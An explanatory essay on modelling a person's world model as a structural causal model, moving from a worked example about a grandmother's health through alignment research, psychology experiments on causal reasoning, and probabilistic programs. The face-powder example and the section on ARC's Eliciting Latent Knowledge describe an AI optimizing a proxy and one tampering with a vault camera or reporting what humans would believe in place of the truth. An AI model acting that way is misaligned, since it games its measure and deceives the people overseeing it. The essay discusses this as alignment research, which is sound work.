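# Formalizing a human's world model as a structural causal model

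## What it means to write a person's world model as a causal model

A world model is whatever a person or machine uses to represent how things are and to predict what would follow from changes. A person's world model includes where the keys are, how a fever usually runs and how the neighbours will react to a new fence, and nobody has ever written one down. A structural causal model (SCM) is far smaller and fully explicit. It consists of a set of variables, an equation that determines each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the outside inputs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework, and researchers in statistics, epidemiology and computer science use it to work out the effects of changes before anyone makes them.

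Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, suppose that a person's beliefs form a causal model and that the things the person cares about are variables in it. They then have to connect those variables to the very different model inside an AI system. Their supposition idealizes the person's actual model by replacing it with a tidier one, in the hope of preserving what matters. How much it preserves depends on the conditions that beliefs must meet to form a causal model, which are substantial.

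### Variables, equations and a distribution

An SCM contains exogenous variables, which are outside inputs whose causes the model does not represent, and endogenous variables, each of which has an equation. In symbols, there is a set U of exogenous variables, a set V of endogenous variables, a function f_X for every X in V, and a joint probability distribution P(U). The function gives the value of X from its direct causes within the model, written pa(X) for "parents", and from its own outside input U_X:

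X = f_X(pa(X), U_X)

Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the list of equations into a causal graph. In the standard case the graph has no cycles, so the values of the outside inputs determine the values of all the other variables. All the randomness in the model comes from P(U), the probability distribution over those inputs.

Suppose a family wants to know whether Grandmother is well, and suppose the following invented numbers describe what they believe.

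- Infection: I=1 (she has one) with probability 0.2.
- Medicine: M=1 (she takes it) with probability 0.7, whether or not she has the infection.
- Drug: D=1 (it would work on her if she took it) with probability 0.8.
- Health: W=1 (she is well) if I=0, or if M=1 and D=1. Otherwise W=0.
- Looks: L=1 (she looks tired) with probability 0.9 if she is unwell and 0.3 if she is well.

I, M and D copy independent outside inputs. L also needs its own input, N, because L can take either value whether she is well or unwell. N is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and L=1 when N is below 0.9 if she is unwell, or below 0.3 if she is well.

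She is unwell only if she has the infection and either skipped the medicine or does not respond to it. So P(W=0) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.088, and P(W=1) = 0.912.

W is a latent variable, meaning the family never observes it directly. They infer how she is from her face, and perhaps from counting the pills in the box. Suppose she looks tired. The overall chance of a tired look is 0.9 × 0.088 + 0.3 × 0.912 = 0.3528, of which illness accounts for 0.0792, so P(W=0 given L=1) = 0.0792 / 0.3528, or about 0.22. Seeing a tired face therefore raises the family's estimate of the chance of illness from roughly 9% to 22%, which means she is still probably fine.

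The graph also implies which variables are irrelevant to which others. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, given its direct causes. Once the family knows that Grandmother is unwell, learning that she skipped her medicine should not change their estimate of how tired she looks, which stays at 0.9. The condition holds automatically when the graph has no loops and the outside inputs are independent of one another. It can fail if the graph is drawn incorrectly. If the medicine made people drowsy, for example, it would affect how tired she looks other than through her health, and the model would need an arrow from M to L.

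The condition also makes such models compact. Specifying a distribution over five yes-or-no variables takes 31 numbers without any structure, but only 13 with this graph. The reduction grows enormously with the number of variables, which is one reason to hope that minds do something similar. Whether people's judgments satisfy the condition is an empirical question.

### Doing and supposing

An intervention, written do(X=x), sets the variable X to x from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. In the model, X=x replaces the equation for X. If a nurse makes sure that Grandmother takes the medicine, M=1 replaces the equation for M. Grandmother is then unwell only if she has the infection and the drug does not work, so P(W=1) under do(M=1) is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

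A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened, given what did happen, had something been different. Say the family knows that Grandmother caught the infection and did not take the medicine. Would she have been well had she taken it? The calculation has three steps:

1. Update. Revise the probabilities of the outside inputs in the light of what happened. The infection is now certain. Nothing has happened that bears on whether the drug would work on her, since she never took it, so D=1 keeps its probability of 0.8.
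2. Intervene. Replace the equation for M with M=1.
3. Predict. Run the equations on the revised inputs. She is well exactly when D=1, so the answer is 0.8.

The forecast under do(M=1) was 0.96 because it averaged over the large chance that she had no infection to begin with. The counterfactual concerns this illness, and the updating step ties it to her case. With weaker evidence, whether she has an infection remains uncertain after updating. If the family knows only that she skipped the medicine and looks tired, the probability of infection rises from 0.2 to about 0.43. The chance that she is in fact well is then 0.57, and the chance that she would have been well with the medicine is about 0.91.

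The equations, and not just the probabilities, make this possible. If we replace the rule for L with a table of its probabilities (0.9 if unwell, 0.3 if well), and do the same for every other variable, we get a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. It supports interventions but determines the answers to fewer counterfactual questions. For example, if Grandmother is unwell and looks tired, somebody might ask whether she would have looked tired had she been well. Under the rule above, she looks tired while unwell only if N is below 0.9, and she would look tired while well only if N is below 0.3, so the probability is 0.3/0.9, or one in three. If the rule instead made a well person look tired when N is *above* 0.7, the table would be the same and no survey or experiment could tell the two rules apart, but the probability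 would drop to 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Saying that a person has an SCM therefore implies that they have a definite rule for such cases. People do answer questions of this kind, but it is much less clear that their answers come from a definite rule.

### Her health and her looks

The family wants Grandmother to be well, which in the model means they want W=1, although nobody observes W. Changing how she looks, L, would not make her well, even though a rested look is excellent evidence that she is. If she looks rested, the probability that she is well is 0.6384 / 0.6472, or about 0.986. But do(L=0), which face powder might achieve, cuts the arrow from W to L and leaves P(W=1) unchanged at 0.912.

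The example also includes a visitor who judges Grandmother's health by her face alone and doesn't know that anyone has interfered. The two columns of figures show the chance that Grandmother is well and the visitor's average estimate of that chance.

| Action | Chance that she is well | Visitor's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| Make sure she takes the medicine | 0.960 | 0.918 |
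| Make her look rested | 0.912 | 0.986 |

An optimizer scored on the visitor's estimate would choose the powder over the medicine by a wide margin, because the medicine barely changes how the grandmother looks. The visitor's inference from looks to health is correct for every grandmother whose looks nobody has tampered with.

The obvious remedy in this tiny model is to score the optimizer on W. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asks what that would mean when W is a variable in somebody's head. He represents a human as a textbook agent whose world model is a causal graph. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. He assumes a clean boundary between the agent and the world, to avoid the puzzles that arise when an agent is part of what it models, and he lets the agent fill in parts of the graph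 only as it needs them. His key assumption is that most of the variables are latent. People's models contain trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from light and sound.

This agent's utility then depends mostly on the true values of latent variables, whatever the agent believes about them. Someone can hope that a person who vanished ten years ago is living happily and never find out. This is the same point as the one about powder and medicine. A harder problem is that a latent variable may have no true value outside the model. Wentworth's example is a man who cares whether ghosts are happy. He does not merely want to *believe* that they are happy, but there are no ghosts. What should an AI trying to help him do?

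Wentworth asks which functions of which variables in the world, or in another world model, match the latent variables in a person's world model, and what "match" means. He grants that sometimes nothing matches, as with ghosts and perpetual motion machines. In other cases, something surely must. Trees form a pattern in the world, and even an alien with a different way of thinking would find it useful to notice that examining one tree yields information about others. Without an account of the match, an AI that adopts the person's model takes on the person's errors, while an AI that keeps its own model may find that the inputs to the person's values don't exist in it.

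He tests several obvious ways of learning values against this setup. If people rank pictures of possible worlds, they will mark down the worlds in which they notice mass graves, and the AI may conclude that they prefer massacres to stay out of the news. This is a larger version of the face powder problem. Asking people to rank the AI's *actions* works only if they can compute the consequences, their models predict well, and the actions fit into those models at all. A premodern thinker's model, for example, would have had no place for genetic engineering. Observing people's choices has problems too, because choices depend on people's estimates, errors included, and the AI can't learn from them whether people care about strangers whom their choices will never affect.

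The argument is strong partly because Wentworth models the human as an agent with no biases, contradictions or vagueness. The problem still appears, so it does not come from human sloppiness. But his closing question still presupposes that the human has definite latent variables to be matched. Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy have both written replies to the problem.

One formal candidate for the matching is an abstraction map, a function from the states of a finer model to those of a coarser one under which interventions at the two levels agree. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, unify several earlier definitions. Each coarse variable X gets a group of fine variables, π(X), and a map τ that turns values of the group into values of X. Each question for the coarse model, such as what follows from do(M=1), gets a counterpart for the fine one. The map is an abstraction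 map if running the fine model under its intervention and translating the result with τ gives the same answer as translating the inputs with τ and running the coarse model under its own intervention. A fine model of Grandmother might track bacteria and the level of the drug in her blood, and fixing the dose in that model and reading off W would have to give 0.96. This test requires a coarse model that has already been specified. In the applications that Lorenz and Tull describe, from climate data to the insides of neural networks, a researcher can write the coarse model down. The test can't be applied to a person's model until somebody has said which variables it contains, what values they take and which interventions on them are allowed.

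### The human Bayes net in *Eliciting latent knowledge*

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the theory of alignment, assumed a world model for the human. Its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report itself, works through the case of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the forecast video looks perfect. The predictor must contain the information that something is wrong, or it could not forecast the video so well. ARC wants to train an additional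 part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, but can train it only on cases in which people are confident of the right answer.

To see what such training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, a graph with a probability for each node given the nodes that point to it. They assume the same of the humans who label the training data, with a different net. A human watches the video, infers probabilities for all her nodes, and reads her answer off the relevant ones. (This asks less of a person than an SCM does. A Bayes net needs no equations, and inference from a video needs no counterfactuals.)

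The desired reporter is the direct translator, which applies a function to the predictor's nodes to get the value of each human node, then answers questions using those values. For example, the predictor might have a node for what is at every point in space, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the human node's value by checking the points one by one. The feared reporter is the human simulator, which uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from seeing them. The two reporters agree wherever people can tell what happened, so the training data cannot distinguish them. They give different answers once somebody has tampered with the camera. When Grandmother is wearing her powder, the human simulator reports 0.986, while a direct translator reports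 0.912 if its predictor has no further information about her health.

The Center acknowledges in a footnote that "in reality a human model of the world is not a Bayes net". It uses the simplification because its method is a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for any possible situation that defeats it. The breaker's situation may be unlikely so long as it is coherent and physically possible, because the Center wants a strategy that works in the worst case. A predictor that runs on a Bayes net is possible, so the breaker can defeat a strategy by showing that it fails for such a predictor. The Center adds that realistic predictors probably do something like Bayes net inference among other things, and that the added complexity is unlikely to make honesty easier to train.

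As written, that defence is about the machine. Soon after publication, a reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, noticed this. He called the human Bayes net a crucial premise and asked why it was a reasonable model of human reasoning. The authors answered by extending the worst case to people. They argued that beings who reasoned with Bayes nets are possible, and that one would not want alignment to fail for them. They added that something like inference on a graph plausibly plays a part in how people understand some things. The reader replied that a solution for the worst case should cover every case, but a solution for Bayes nets covers only Bayes nets. He also suggested that if messier minds make the problem no easier, then the Bayes net is not the worst case.

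The authors largely agreed. The Bayes net was one move by the breaker, and once a builder beat it, the breaker could respond with people who do not use Bayes nets. The authors thought it very plausible that this would produce new counterexamples. They also tried other simple models of the mind, such as one that deduces everything from axioms, and met much the same obstacles. They expected that if the problem had no solution, it would have none even for humans who use Bayes nets. The reader accepted the explanation of the game but was still wary of so much talk about concepts in a human's Bayes net without an account of why that is "anywhere near a sensible model of humans".

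He was right to, though the defence does hold for its main intended use. If a method must work for every possible human, one Bayes net human for whom it fails is enough to reject it, however unlike real people she is. But a method that succeeds with her has passed only one test, and the hope that it will pass the rest is based on a few other imaginary minds that are simple in much the same way.

The training strategies in Christiano and colleagues' report do not mention Bayes nets, so nobody would have to write down a person's net to use one of them. But the report's definition of success depends on the net. The direct translator counts as honest because it gives each human node its correct value. If a person has no such node, or has something that behaves like a node only in ordinary circumstances, it is unclear what the reporter should have said. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in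 a footnote that they cannot specify the translating functions precisely or say why one should expect them to exist. They also treat all humans as sharing a single net.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* limits the harm from this idealization by sticking to unambiguous questions. A thief who swaps the diamond and runs off with it is a clear case. Someone who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years is not, and the paper leaves such cases out. Within those limits the idealization does little harm. It can handle the question of whether Grandmother is in hospital, but a good deal of what people value is more like whether she is *well*, at ninety, with a bad hip and good spirits, which is a question the paper sets aside.

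Jacob Hilton (2024), in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, lists eliciting latent knowledge as one of the Center's two central subproblems but says that the Center no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. The favoured idea by then was to explain mathematically how a network produces its answers and to raise an alarm when an answer is produced abnormally. This would catch some tampering without a map into a person's concepts, so it does not show what those concepts are. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, announces his return as executive director and puts the chance of reaching the Center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He adds in the comments that the Center cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

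## Do people's judgments obey a causal graph?

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people's judgments follow causal graphs, mostly using invented systems of three or four variables. People distinguish causes from effects and interventions from observations, as a graph requires. But their estimates also depend on variables that the graph makes irrelevant.

### Evidence for a graph

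The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues argued in *A Theory of Causal Learning in Children* (2004) that children build "causal maps", representations of what causes what, which they model as causal Bayesian networks. Some of their evidence comes from a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right kind of block, a "blicket", on it. In one condition, children saw block A set off the machine alone, block B fail to set it off alone, and the two blocks together set it off twice. The machine had therefore worked two of the three times B was on it. In a comparison condition, B was always alone on the machine and also set it off two times out of three. Young children were much more likely to call B a blicket in the comparison condition. If they had only counted how often the machine worked with B on it, they would have judged B the same way in both conditions.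 They seem to have taken A's effect into account when judging B.

Waldmann and Holyoak (1992), in *Predictive and Diagnostic Learning Within Causal Models*, tested whether people's judgments depend on the direction of the causal arrows. Participants studied descriptions of fictitious people and learned that one feature of a person's appearance went with a certain outcome. Later, a second feature appeared whenever the first did. Some participants believed that the features caused the outcome, an emotional response in onlookers. They gave the second feature little credit as a cause, since the first already accounted for the outcome. Others believed that the outcome was a disease and the features were its symptoms. They accepted the second feature as readily as the first, because a disease can have many symptoms. Both groups saw the same cases, so the difference came from the causal direction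 they assumed.

Sloman and Lagnado (2005), in *Do We "do"?*, tested whether people distinguish seeing from doing. They described a rocket ship in which the movement of component A makes component B move, and asked whether A was moving when B was not. People were much more likely to think A was still moving when somebody had *prevented* B from moving than when somebody had only *observed* B at rest. This matches the difference between do(B=0), which cuts the arrow from A to B, and the observation B=0, which is evidence about A.

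A person could pass all of these tests with only a rough idea of which variables cause which, and no definite probabilities. People's judgments fit the graph less well in tests that require numerical answers.

### Irrelevant causes and missing discounts

The Markov condition makes some variables irrelevant once others are known. In the chain from infection to health to looks, I → W → L, suppose the family knows that Grandmother is well. The chance that she looks tired is then 0.3, whether she never had an infection or has one that the medicine is holding off. (The comparison works only while she is well, because in this model she can't be unwell without an infection.) If the family answered 0.25 without the infection and 0.40 with it, psychologists would call this a Markov violation. The same test works on a common cause, a variable with two effects. Once people know the cause, learning about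 one effect should not change their estimate of the other.

Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, tested 51 undergraduates under conditions that favored correct answers. The students played physiologists studying three quantities, such as the levels of three neurotransmitters. They saw the arrows on a screen, went through 32 cases, and then estimated how many of 20 new people would have a high level of one quantity, with a small payment for each correct answer. On the chain, when the middle variable was high, the correct proportion was 0.75 regardless of the variable at the far end. The students' average was 0.78 when the far variable was also high and 0.59 when it was low. On the common cause, the averages were 0.77 and 0.65. Of the 51 students, 44 leaned this way, so a confused minority can't account for the result.

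The other standard departure concerns explaining away, which means lowering belief in one cause of a known effect after learning that another cause was present. A cough can illustrate Rottman and Hastie's test. Suppose flu and asthma each have a probability of 0.5, each produces a cough half the time, and nothing else causes coughing. A coughing patient without asthma must have flu. For a patient with asthma, the chance of a cough is 0.75 with flu and 0.5 without it, so the probability of flu in a coughing patient with asthma is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. The estimate for flu should therefore be 0.4 lower when asthma is present than when it is absent. The students, working with physiological variables that had this structure, did not explain away at all, giving estimates of 0.70 when the other cause was present and 0.69 when it was absent.

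They did understand some of what the arrows implied, though. When they knew nothing about the effect, they correctly treated the two causes as unrelated. Their average judgments were 0.52 and 0.51, and the correct value was 0.50.

Derringer and Rottman (2018), in *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, collect the sizes of both departures found in earlier experiments. For a correct reasoner, the second column would be zero and the third would match the fourth.

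| Experiments | Markov violation | Explaining away found | Explaining away required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehder and Waldmann (2017), two conditions | 0.06 and 0.15 | about 0.15 and 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Rottman and Hastie (2016), two experiments | 0.19 and 0.13 | −0.01 and 0.17 | 0.40 and 0.67 |
| Park and Sloman (2013), third experiment | −0.01 to 0.21 | | |

People make these errors even when no one tells them what causes what. Being told that X causes Y may make the errors worse, perhaps because people read too much into it, and Rehder and Waldmann's participants did best when they learned from data alone. To remove this influence, Derringer and Rottman said nothing about causes to their 230 online participants, who learned about the features of fictional microbes from 55 to 58 examples. For data that fit a chain, the two correct answers were 0.83 and 0.80, but the average estimates were 0.75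 and 0.52. In one of the sets with two causes of one effect, estimates should have fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 but fell only from 0.62 to 0.53.

A rested look can come from good health or from face powder. A visitor who learns about the powder should lower the probability that Grandmother is well from 0.986 back to 0.912. If explaining away is as weak here as in the laboratory, telling people that somebody has tampered with the evidence will only partly undo the effect of the tampering.

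### Hidden variables, doubts and short samples

One explanation is that people reason correctly but about a different graph, because they know that the world contains more than the experimenter's three variables and may add some of their own. Suppose they add a shared disabler, something unmentioned that can block both effects of a common cause. The absence of one effect is then a sign that the disabler is at work, which makes the other effect less likely. This predicts larger violations when the two links run through the same mechanism. Park and Sloman found this, as Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023) recount in *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning*. In one version, wires of the same colour or of different colours joined the parts of a machine, and violations were larger when the colours matched. But a shared disabler can't explain the violations that people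 also commit when the cause is absent, since there is then nothing to disable. To explain those, people would have to be assuming hidden causes as well.

*Agents and Causes* (Mayrhofer and Waldmann, 2015) suggests that people picture some causes as agents. When an agent fails to act, it tends to fail for all its effects at once, whereas a failure in a receiver affects only that receiver. Mayrhofer and Waldmann described aliens whose thoughts influence other aliens. Violations were larger when the cause was a sender that transmitted its thoughts than when the other aliens read its mind, though the graph's arrows were the same in both cases. A graph can also represent this difference by including a variable for whether the sender is working.

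Marchant and colleagues leave the variables alone and question people's confidence in the model. Somebody who has just heard that low interest rates cause small trade deficits may reasonably doubt it, or doubt that it holds everywhere. Let h range over the models that a person thinks possible, and suppose that every one of them is a chain X → Y → Z. Then

P(Z | X, Y) = Σ_h P(Z | Y, h) · P(h | X, Y)

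X is irrelevant within each model, but it affects how much weight each model gets. Seeing X and Y occur together suggests that the links are strong, which makes Z more likely.

In Marchant and colleagues' version, a person gives some weight to the experimenter's model and the rest to a model with no links. Fitted to data from 43 people, the weight on the experimenter's model was 0.59. On a chain whose links work about three times in four, the mixture gives 0.67 when the far variable is present and 0.61 when it is absent, while the experimenter's model alone gives 0.75 for both. For the flu and asthma problem, the mixture moves the estimate from 0.71 to 0.56, while the experimenter's model moves it from 1 to 0.6. Both changes are in the right direction, and the mixture fitted 40 of the 43 people better than the standard model did, but the changes are too small. When the middle variable was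 present, people in that data set violated the Markov condition by more than the mixture does, and on average they judged one cause *more* likely when the other was present. A weight of 0.59 also implies a lot of doubt about a model that the experimenter has just taught, and Marchant and colleagues concede that inattention may have lowered it.

The remaining explanation accepts the graph and blames the calculation. Rehder and Davis (2021), in *Testing a Process Model of Causal Reasoning With Inhibitory Causal Links*, describe a theory called the mutation sampler, on which people reason by imagining complete concrete cases. For Grandmother it would go like this:

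1. Start from a prototype, a case that fits every causal link at a glance. Here the prototypes are "infected, unwell, tired" and "not infected, well, rested".
2. Pick one variable at random and imagine it changed.
3. If the new case is at least as probable, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. "Not infected, well, rested" has a probability of 0.56 and "not infected, well, tired" has 0.24, so the move from rested to tired happens 0.24/0.56, or 43%, of the time.
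4. Repeat, count the visits to each case, and answer the question from the counts.

After thousands of steps, the counts match the true probabilities. Rehder and Davis assume that people stop after about a dozen, when the starting points still have too much influence. If each run has 12 cases and half the runs start from each prototype, the estimated chance that a well Grandmother looks tired is about 0.28 without an infection and 0.43 with one. The correct figure is 0.3 for both. The estimates differ because a run that starts with a sick Grandmother usually reaches a well one by changing only her health, which leaves her infected and tired. The graph has no arrow from infection to looks, but the short sample produces a violation about as large as those in people's judgments.

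### Making the violations disappear

Rehder and Davis used the sampler to make a new prediction. If a cause promotes one effect and prevents another, the prototypes have one effect present and the other absent, so the violation should change sign. It did in a study of 72 undergraduates. But a shared disabler and doubt about the model both predict the same reversal, which makes the result less decisive. For example, if low interest rates are supposed to prevent high savings and savings are high anyway, something may have disabled the cause or the model may be wrong, and either possibility makes the other effect of low rates doubtful too.

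*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) reports a sharper test with four variables, in which X causes both A and B, and A and B each influence Z. In the economic version, X was low interest rates, A small trade deficits, B high retirement savings and Z high job mobility. People who know X should treat A and B as independent. Rehder divided 112 undergraduates between two conditions, one in which every link was positive and one in which one link into Z was negative (for example, high savings *prevent* high job mobility). With one negative link, X makes Z more likely by one route and less likely by the other. No case fits all four links, so the sampler has no prototype to start from and predicts no violation of independence.

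The average violation was 9.6 points on a 100-point scale when all links were positive. With one negative link it was 2.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Explanations based on disablers, agents and doubt do not easily explain this difference. The question was about X, A and B, and the negative link concerned only Z, so any hidden disabler of X's effects that people imagined, or any doubts they had about X, should have been present in both conditions.

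The disappearance of the violation is better established than the reason for it. People might have thought longer because the story was puzzling. Rehder fitted a version of the model for that alternative, which kept the prototypes and required about 32 to 36 imagined cases per answer, compared with about 16 for the version without prototypes. He prefers the version without prototypes because it is simpler, but the two fitted almost equally well. The standard model, which has no sampling, fitted slightly better than either.

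Marchant and colleagues point out that the sampler has problems too. More time should allow more samples and so shrink the violations, yet time pressure has reduced people's overall accuracy without changing the size of their violations. The sampler also doesn't explain why the colour of a wire should matter. Marchant and colleagues think that several of these explanations hold at once, and the evidence favours that view. The effects of mechanisms and agents seem to come from knowledge that the experimenter's graph left out, while the effect of an irrelevant negative link seems to come from a flaw in how people compute.

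### Language models on the same problems

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about causes, so their judgments can be compared with people's. Dettki, Lake, Wu and Rehder (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?*, gave four models problems with two causes of one effect and compared their answers with those of Rehder and Waldmann's human participants. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more in line with the graph than GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did. All four models treated the two causes as related when the graph makes them independent, though Claude did so least. In 2026, Dettki and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 20 models, most of which showed neither the weak explaining away nor the Markov violations typical of people.

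People do little explaining away, so a model can easily do more, and the amount varies with the people tested. It was about 0.15 and 0.25 in Rehder and Waldmann's two conditions, and ranged from nothing to 0.17 in Rottman and Hastie's experiments. A gap between a model and "humans" therefore means little unless we know which condition the human figure came from. The correct amount is also unclear because, as Rottman and Hastie note, a verbal description such as "X and Z both cause Y" omits how strong the causes are, and weak causes call for little explaining away. Dettki and colleagues suggest that people allow for causes that the problem doesn't mention, while most of the models apply the stated rules. If so, the models are better at the textbook exercise, and a graph fitted to their answers would be a poor guide to what people believe.

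### A richer graph or a worse calculation

Suppose the family does say 0.28 and 0.43. Someone writing down the family's model could fit these answers by adding an arrow from infection to looks, or by adding a hidden variable, such as frailty, that makes Grandmother prone both to infections and to looking tired. They could also leave the graph unchanged and attribute the discrepancy to a small sample.

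These three models give different predictions for what would happen if a doctor removed the infection while Grandmother's health stayed good. With the extra arrow, her chance of looking tired would fall from 0.43 to 0.28. With frailty, it would stay at 0.43, because curing the infection would not make her less frail. On the original graph, it would be 0.3 with or without the infection. The family's two estimates don't show which model is theirs. Asking them directly about the doctor would help, and people's grasp of the difference between seeing and doing gives some reason to trust the answer. But they would work it out with the same unreliable reasoning.

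If people hold a richer graph than the experimenter drew, the formalization can still work, but it needs more variables, many of which nobody has mentioned. If they compute badly on a good graph, the causal model describes their knowledge but not their judgments. That may be tolerable for the direct translator that Christiano and colleagues hope for, which has to capture what "well" means to the family but doesn't have to reproduce their calculations. But anyone trying to recover the graph from what people say needs a theory of their errors first, or has to estimate one along with the graph.

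## Fixed graphs and programs that build graphs

An SCM's definition includes a fixed list of variables. The family's model of Grandmother has five, so if the doctor mentions a second medicine, or a new neighbour starts bringing his children round, the model has no variable for it and somebody has to write a different model. People do this all the time without noticing. They reason about aunts they have only just heard of and about what would have happened if more guests had come, and nobody could list in advance everything they might have to consider.

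### Rules that generate graphs

One solution is to suppose that people have rules for making graphs as well as the graphs themselves. *Intuitive Theories as Grammars for Causal Inference* (Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Niyogi, 2007) compares such rules to the grammar of a language, which lets speakers produce sentences nobody has said before. The paper's causal grammar for illness sorts variables into behaviours, diseases and symptoms, and allows arrows only from behaviours to diseases and from diseases to symptoms. Someone who knows this grammar can infer that a new disease might cause coughing but that coughing can't cause the disease.

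A grammar describes how graphs are generated, but each graph still has a finite list of variables. Asking what would have happened with three more visitors requires adding variables to that list, whereas do(X=x) only sets the value of a variable already on it.

A probabilistic program makes random choices, and the list itself can depend on them. Each run generates one possible situation. Suppose each visitor gives Grandmother an infection with probability 0.1. The program draws the number of visitors, N, and then draws, for each visitor, whether she catches an infection from them. Her chance of infection is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 0.19 for two visitors and 0.41 for five. Suppose two came and she caught nothing. If three more had come, she would have had an infection with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 0.27, and with the earlier figures for the medicine she would have been unwell with probability 0.12.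 An ordinary SCM could reproduce these figures with a single variable for the number of visitors, but to keep track of who each visitor was, it would need variables for each of them in advance.

Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg (2015), in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, use programs of this kind as a theory of human concepts. In their model of a tug-of-war, strength is a function that takes a person's name and returns a number. The program draws the number the first time the name comes up and reuses it afterwards, so adding a player doesn't require a new model. Chater and Oaksford (2013), in *Programs as Causal Models*, argue that programs have a causal structure of their own, because changing a value partway through a run changes what follows. They suggest that the mind uses such programs as models of the world.

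### Intervening on a program

The philosopher Thomas Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, defines an intervention on a program. In an SCM, an intervention replaces an equation, and the result is whatever solves the new set of equations. A program carries out its instructions in order, and a later instruction could overwrite a variable, so Icard's intervention holds the variable at a chosen value for the whole run. Any instruction that would change the variable has no effect on it, and the rest of the program runs as before.

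His main example is an exam to which students usually forget to bring pencils. A student is prepared if she brought a pencil or if there are enough spares for everyone who needs one. All the students turn out to be prepared. Would they all have been prepared if another five had come? The program runs as follows:

1. Decide at random whether some arrangement guarantees as many spare pencils as students.
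2. Draw the number of students, N.
3. Set the number of spares to N if the arrangement exists. Otherwise draw it at random.
4. For each student from 1 to N, decide at random whether she brought a pencil.
5. Check whether the spares cover everyone who didn't.
6. For each student from 1 to N, mark her as prepared if she brought a pencil or the spares suffice.

We answer the question by keeping only the runs in which everyone is prepared, raising N by five and continuing with the altered program. The answer is certainly yes if the arrangement exists. Otherwise, the spares probably only just sufficed, and five more forgetful students would have exhausted them. For someone who doesn't know whether the arrangement exists, seeing everyone prepared is evidence that it does. Suppose its prior probability is 0.5, and without it everyone is prepared only 5% of the time. The observation then raises its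 probability to 0.5/0.525, or about 0.95. If the probability of a yes without the arrangement is 0.2, the overall probability of a yes is about 0.96. These numbers are invented, but Icard's program gives the same pattern without setting any limit on the number of students.

Some of the program's dependencies are not causal in the usual sense. For example, the number of students determines whether there is a seventh student at all, but it doesn't *cause* that student to have a pencil. Icard's graphs use the same arrow for causation and for this other kind of dependence. He notes that this blurs a distinction philosophers have drawn, and he doubts that ordinary thinking separates the two sharply.

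A race between a tortoise and a hare adds random events that unfold over time. The tortoise starts at 1 and moves forward one place per step. The hare starts at 0, and at each step it has a one in four chance of jumping between one and seven places, all equally likely. The race ends when the hare draws level with or passes the tortoise. At the first step the hare needs a jump of at least two, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7, or 0.21. The second step adds another 0.14, so the probability that the hare has caught up by time 2 is about 0.36. Holding the hare at 1 at time 1 prevents the race from ending at that step. The hare then needs a jump of at least two at the second step, so the probability that it has caught up by time 2 falls to 0.21.

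The program can also answer counterfactuals. Suppose the hare jumped one place at time 1, stayed put at time 2 and jumped three places at time 3, which brought it level at position 4. If it had not made the first jump, the same later random choices would have left it at position 3, one place behind. Its chance of catching up at the next step would then have been 3/14. This calculation updates, intervenes and predicts as in the Grandmother example, with the run's random choices as the outside inputs.

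Programs can also run forever, which an SCM without loops can't do. The hare averages one place per step, the same as the tortoise, and is certain to catch up eventually. If the tortoise were even slightly faster, there would be some chance that the hare never caught up and the program never stopped. The probabilities of the program's possible results would then add up to less than 1.

### Bea, Cam and the order of events

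Programs can differ from standard SCMs in their logic as well as their flexibility, as a case from Icard shows. Alf has two neighbours, Bea and Cam. Each would want to help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already helping. Each checks whether the other is on the way, sees nobody, gets ready and sets off without checking again. So if Alf were in trouble, both Bea and Cam would go. It also seems true that if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would *not* go.

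A=1 means that Alf is in trouble. B=1 means that Bea goes, and C=1 means that Cam goes. D=1 means that Bea intends to go, and E=1 means that Cam intends to go. Every variable starts at 0, and the program has four lines.

| Line | Holding A at 1 | Holding A and B at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If A=1 and C=0, set D to 1 | D becomes 1 | D becomes 1 |
| If A=1 and B=0, set E to 1 | E becomes 1 | B is 1, so E stays 0 |
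| Set B to the value of D | B becomes 1 | B stays at 1 |
| Set C to the value of E | C becomes 1 | C stays 0 |

No standard SCM over these variables can give both results. If setting A=1 leads to B=1 and C=1, then also replacing the equation for B with B=1 leaves C at 1, because the old values still satisfy every equation and a model without cycles has only one solution. Forcing an event that would have happened anyway therefore makes no difference in an SCM, but it does in the program, because Bea is then on her way earlier than she would have been.

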